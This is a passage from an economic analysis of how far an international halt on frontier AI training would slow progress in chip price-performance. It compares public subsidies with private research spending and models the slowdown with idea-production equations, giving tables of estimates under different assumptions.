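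These estimates imply that state support is more useful in one respect, because a factory that one government keeps busy can help chipmakers elsewhere. Chipmakers learn little from an idle factory, whoever paid for it. The help also depends on companies sharing tools, engineers and customers across borders, which governments have been restricting.

Japan's Rapidus comes closer to being a company that develops a leading-edge process mainly with public money. Eight Japanese companies founded it with 7.3 billion yen, and by 2025 the government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen (roughly $11 billion). Rapidus plans to start mass production of 2-nanometre chips in 2027, using technology from IBM. Its funding shows that a government will sometimes pay for advanced chips before customers have committed to buying them. But like the Chinese programme, Rapidus is mainly trying to catch up with companies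 that already have customers to support them.

### Public money against private spending

These programmes look small beside what the leading companies now spend. The comparisons below take TSMC's 2026 capital budget as $62 billion.

| Public money | Amount | Private equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act, all direct funding | $52.7 billion over about five years | Ten months of TSMC's capital budget |
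| CHIPS Act factory money | $39 billion | Seven to eight months of that budget |
| CHIPS Act research money | $11 billion, or about $2.2 billion a year | Less than a tenth of yearly research spending at TSMC and Nvidia |
| China's three national phases | 687 billion yuan, or about $95 billion | About eighteen months of TSMC's capital budget |
| Rapidus | About $11 billion | Two months of that budget |

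The table leaves out tax credits and China's local funds, which could add a great deal to the public total. It also compares public money with a building programme that TSMC wouldn't need in a halt. Governments trying to preserve progress would have little reason to pay for factories that only AI demand would have required.

Research would be much cheaper to protect. If Nvidia's research budget fell from $18.5 billion to the $3 billion a year that its other customers might support, replacing the difference would cost about $15.5 billion a year, which the United States could afford. South Korea's government set a precedent by paying for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s, though that industry was much smaller and was catching up. Persuading a government to pay for better accelerators after it had halted frontier AI training would be harder than finding the money.

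### Whether governments would want to pay

Governments would have security reasons to keep supporting chips throughout a halt. Countries would still need processors for weapons, communications and ordinary industry. A government that didn't trust its rivals to keep to the agreement might also fund accelerator research so that it could resume training quickly. An international halt could then increase public spending on accelerators even though private customers had stopped buying them.

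Most past policies had other aims, however. Of the 58 policies that Goldberg and colleagues examined, 38 had economic growth and development among their goals, 23 had international competitiveness, and only six had national security. Security first appeared in their data in 2018 and the data end in 2022, so it has probably become more important since. But a government that supports chips for growth and exports would have less reason to continue if the industry's largest market collapsed.

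Security policy doesn't always call for better price-performance. A military that needs a reliable supply of proven chips may prefer to fund a domestic factory using an older process over research on a faster one. Even governments that want the newest processes can justify the funding by pointing to phones, ordinary servers and weapons, none of which need HBM or the large packages that AI accelerators use.

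The overhang argument would give officials a reason to cut accelerator funding as part of the halt. Natcast lost its promised money within months of a change of administration, even though officials had no such reason then. Public support is therefore more likely to preserve factories and general process research than to keep accelerators improving at their recent pace. The main exception would be a country that continued to treat AI computing as a strategic race.

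## How far a halt would slow chip progress: estimates with numbers

Governments and customers outside AI could keep part of chip research going through a halt. How much chips would still improve depends on how closely progress follows research effort. Economists often describe that relationship with one equation:

g = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

- *g* is the growth rate of chip performance per dollar.
- *S* is research effort, usually measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers.
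- *λ* (lambda) measures how strongly growth responds to effort. If it is 1, halving the effort halves the growth rate. If it is 0, effort makes no difference.
- *A* is the level of price-performance that chips have already reached.
- *β* (beta) measures how much harder further gains become as *A* rises. If it is 0, they don't get harder at all.
- *a* is a constant that fits the equation to the data.

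Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace the equation to work on economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Researchers have since applied it to particular technologies, including computer hardware, crops and medicine. If *β* is above 0, price-performance can keep growing at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing too:

growth of *A* = λ × growth of *S* ÷ β

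### How much more research Moore's law needs

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to their 2017 working paper, they estimated how many researchers could have been hired by adding up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from 1971 to 2014 and dividing it by the wages of college graduates. Density kept doubling about every two years while this number rose 18-fold, so progress per researcher fell by 6.8% a year.

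The 18-fold increase depends on what counts as chip research. Many of the companies also made other products, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of their research was on chips. Different versions of this estimate give increases between 8-fold and 26-fold, so it is much more certain that research increased than by how much.

They then estimated *β* by dividing the yearly fall in progress per researcher, about 7%, by the growth in density, about 35%. That gives 0.2, compared with 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. Chip research is therefore unusually rewarding. Progress per researcher fell quickly because companies kept adding researchers, and Bloom and colleagues think they did so because demand for better chips was growing so fast. A halt would give companies less reason to keep adding researchers.

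*Must-Read*, a commentary on the website of the research organisation Equitable Growth, questions whether the result is surprising. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times denser since 1970, so the latest doubling was a far larger step than the first. It questions whether a steady number of researchers should be expected to produce steady exponential growth. This is a reasonable objection to the paper's framing, but it doesn't affect the estimate of a halt, because keeping density doubling still requires funding the extra research.

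### Later estimates of the returns to chip research

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses a similar estimate to forecast how quickly AI might advance. In the full text, the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson compares performance per dollar with the total companies had ever spent on chip research, adjusted for inflation. He defines the return, *r*, as the number of times performance per dollar doubles when this total doubles once. In the equation above, *r* is λ ÷ β.

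| Period | *r* | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in total research to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

The growth rates are continuous, so 28% is equivalent to annual growth of about 32%. Davidson's central estimate was 5.2, which implies a *β* of about 0.19 if *λ* is 1, almost exactly what Bloom and colleagues found.

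Davidson took his research spending from their dataset, extended it past 2015 and changed only the measure of progress, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, also start from the 2023 report's return of about 5. They assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, with equipment and materials as the rest, which gives a return of about 3 for human effort alone. All three estimates therefore rest largely on one record of chip companies' research spending.

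Davidson describes his numbers for this part of the forecast as wild guesses based on weakly relevant data. He also expected growth in performance per dollar to keep slowing during the 2020s, as growth in total research slowed. Epoch AI has since measured growth of 49% a year, although with a different method. Davidson had noted that growth could be faster than he forecast, because his figures covered research across the whole chip industry and he thought research aimed specifically at AI chips was probably growing faster.

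### An illustration: research falls by half

Suppose that price-performance would grow 49% a year without a halt, that *λ* is 1, and that *β* is small enough to ignore. The continuous growth rate is then ln 1.49, or about 0.40. If a halt halves research effort, that rate falls to about 0.20, and price-performance grows about 22% a year.

Chip progress would probably not slow immediately, because companies have already designed or funded the chips due by about the end of 2028. The last row of the table assumes that these chips keep progress on trend for two years.

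| Case | Computing per dollar after three years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 3.3 times | 54 times |
| Growth halves immediately | 1.8 times | 7.3 times |
| Growth halves after two years | 2.7 times | 11 times |

Over three years, the lag matters more than any other factor. A developer who resumed training after three years could buy 2.7 times as much computing per dollar, mostly because of chips that companies had paid for before the halt. Over ten years, the lag matters less, and a dollar buys only a fifth of the computing it would have bought without the halt.

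After two years at full speed and eight at half speed, chips would have made six years of normal progress. This is true for any original growth rate, but the amount of computing a dollar buys depends on that rate. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, 36% a year, a dollar would buy 6 times as much computing after ten years, compared with 22 times as much without the slowdown. At the high end, 66% a year, it would buy 21 times as much instead of 159.

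### If growth responds less to research, or gains get harder

Halving research would slow growth by less than half if *λ* is below 1. It could be below 1 because laboratories sometimes duplicate each other's work, and because a company that has to cut its budget will try to drop its least promising projects first. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many earlier estimates, mostly not about chips, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort.

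Bloom and colleagues set *λ* to 1 in their main calculations, partly because research spending already reflects differences in talent, since less able researchers earn less. But they thought *λ* might be lower over short periods, when companies change their research effort suddenly. A halt would be a sudden change. With a *λ* of 0.75, they calculated that progress per researcher fell by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%.

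A value above 1 is also possible. A new manufacturing process works only when all its main parts do, so a company that can afford half the research may get nothing to sell for several years.

Including *β* has the opposite effect to lowering *λ*. If research effort stays constant, the equation gives

A after *t* years = A₀ × (1 + β × g₀ × t)^(1/β)

where A₀ and g₀ are the level and growth rate at the start. The next table repeats the illustration, with research halved and two protected years.

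| *λ* | *β* | Growth once the two years end | After three years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22% a year | 2.7 times | 11 times |
| 0.75 | 0 | 27% a year | 2.8 times | 15 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | 33% a year | 2.9 times | 21 times |
| 1 | 0.2 | 22%, slowing to 16% | 2.7 times | 9 times |

These choices barely matter over three years, but over ten years *λ* matters much more than *β*. Replacing the *β* of 0.2 with the values implied by Davidson's highest and lowest returns gives a last result that ranges only from about 8.6 to 9.4.

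*λ* is also very hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues report that data on research effort often explain progress no better than an equation with *λ* set to 0, in which cutting research does no harm, as the simple overhang argument assumes. The data probably do no better because effort and progress have both grown too smoothly for statistics to separate them, which is also a problem for learning curves. Companies have never halved research for years to see what happens to chips, so nobody has the data that would settle the question.

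### Training-only and full halts

Nobody has measured how much research money a halt would remove, so we assume 10% to 30% for a training-only halt and 30% to 70% for a full halt.

A 10% loss of chip research would match the largest yearly fall worldwide during past slumps. That seems a fair guess for a training-only halt in which orders for inference soon replace the lost training orders. A 30% loss would be more likely if inference grew slowly and companies spent several years using up idle training chips.

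How much a full halt would slow chip progress depends on whose research matters. Without data-centre customers, Nvidia might lose $15.5 billion of its $18.5 billion research budget, while TSMC could keep its research budget of about $10 billion. That would cut the two companies' combined research spending by 54%, or by 66% if TSMC also reduced its research by a third.

But accelerators also benefit from research at memory makers, toolmakers and other chip companies. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates industry-wide research spending at about $80 billion in 2022. A $15.5 billion cut at Nvidia would be about 19% of that, and cuts at companies that supply AI data centres could raise the loss to perhaps 30%. Davidson thinks that research on AI chips matters more in the short term, when designers can still adapt existing processes to AI, and that broader research matters more over longer periods.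 If so, most of the slowdown from a full halt might come in the years just after the funded projects ended.

The table assumes two protected years and a *λ* of 1. The first two columns of results ignore *β*. The last column sets *β* to 0.2 and assumes that research never grows again after the initial loss.

| Research lost | After five years | After ten years | After ten years, if gains get harder and research stays flat |
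|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 times | 54 times | 26 times |
| 10% | 6.5 times | 39 times | 21 times |
| 30% | 5.1 times | 21 times | 14 times |
| 50% | 4.0 times | 11 times | 9 times |
| 70% | 3.2 times | 6 times | 5 times |

On these assumptions, computing would become 5.1 to 6.5 times cheaper during a five-year training-only halt, compared with 7.3 times without a halt, so most of the hardware overhang would still build up. In a five-year full halt, computing would become 3.2 to 5.1 times cheaper, which is still enough to matter to anyone planning for the end of the halt.

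If *β* is ignored, a simple formula gives the delay:

years behind trend = (1 − (1 − L)^λ) × (length of halt − 2)

Here *L* is the share of research lost, and the halt lasts at least two years. With a *λ* of 1, chips would be about four to eleven months behind after a five-year training-only halt, and about eleven months to two years behind after a five-year full halt. Lowering *λ* to 0.5 reduces the longest of these delays from 2.1 years to 1.4.

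Given the last column, whether inference revenue keeps growing might matter more in a long training-only halt than how much money chipmakers lose in the first year. With a *β* of 0.2, research effort has to grow by about 8% a year to keep price-performance growing at 49%. If research effort fell 10% and then stayed flat, a dollar would buy 21 times as much chip performance after ten years, compared with 42 times as much if research effort resumed its 8% annual growth after the fall.

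### Whether efficiency depends on total spending

In an online discussion about AI training after 2030, one participant argued that hardware efficiency depends on total spending on computing. If spending on AI chips levelled off, the participant reasoned, Nvidia's research would too, and efficiency gains might fall to nearly zero.

The equation supports the first part of this argument but not the last. If research stayed at its present level and *β* was 0.2, growth would fall from 49% a year to about 25% after ten years. Each year of research would still add to what engineers know, though by a smaller proportion of the total. A sudden cut does more harm at first than a freeze, because it slows growth as soon as the funded projects run out.

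One reply was that price-performance has followed its trend for decades, even though the source of the improvements kept changing and people often failed to predict the next one. Advances in chipmaking also take many years, so the industry had not yet seen the full benefit of what companies spent during the AI boom. The long trend is good reason to doubt a forecast of no progress. However, companies sustained it by spending more and more on research, so it is weak evidence about what happens when they stop increasing that spending.

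Another participant attributed about 25% a year of the improvement in performance per square millimetre of silicon to denser transistors and 10% to Nvidia's designs, leaving aside lower-precision number formats and sparsity. If that is right, phone makers could fund the larger part, and the first participant accepted that they might pay for enough transistor research to keep density rising. But lower precision has accounted for much of the progress in accelerators, and Nvidia's chief scientist expects diminishing returns from new manufacturing processes, so phone makers would probably preserve less of the improvement than these figures suggest.

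The same reply included an estimate that price-performance would improve about 40% a year until 2045 if AI did not reach human level. Part of that came from a one-time fourfold gain as Nvidia's profit margin shrank. Without it, the estimate would be closer to 31% a year, from 25% more performance per area and about 5% lower manufacturing costs each year.

### Price cuts, lost teams and AI design tools

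The equation leaves out price cuts after a halt. If growth halved immediately and prices also halved, a dollar would buy 3.6 times as much computing after three years, slightly more than without a halt, but only about 15 times as much after ten.

Research could also shrink by less than its budget. Erdil and colleagues note that doubling the budget of an already large field may buy less than twice as much research, because companies bid up the cost of the people they need. In a halt, smaller budgets could push costs down instead. If engineers' pay and laboratory costs fell by 20%, a 50% budget cut would reduce the amount of research by only about 38%.

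Losing engineering teams would delay chip progress further, even after the halt ended. The equation assumes companies can restore research effort as soon as they have the money. In practice, they would have to find engineers who had moved to other work or retired, and then train new ones. If research had fallen by half and took four years after the halt to rise steadily back to its old level, chips would fall another year behind the trend during the recovery, even with *λ* at 1 and no further loss of customers.

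A company could reduce this damage by cutting equipment and materials before people. If human work accounts for 60% of research inputs, as Davidson and colleagues assume, and human and other inputs can partly replace each other, halving the other inputs would reduce research effort by about 24%, compared with 34% for halving human work. The loss from cutting equipment and materials could be greater, though, because test wafers and new machines are hard to do without for long.

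AI tools for chip design would make each engineer more productive. On the same assumption, doubling what each engineer can do would raise research effort by about 52%, enough to offset a one-third loss of research funding. Under a training-only halt, chip companies could keep using existing models and find new uses for them. Under a full halt, they might lose those tools as well as customers, so research effort could fall by a larger percentage than funding.
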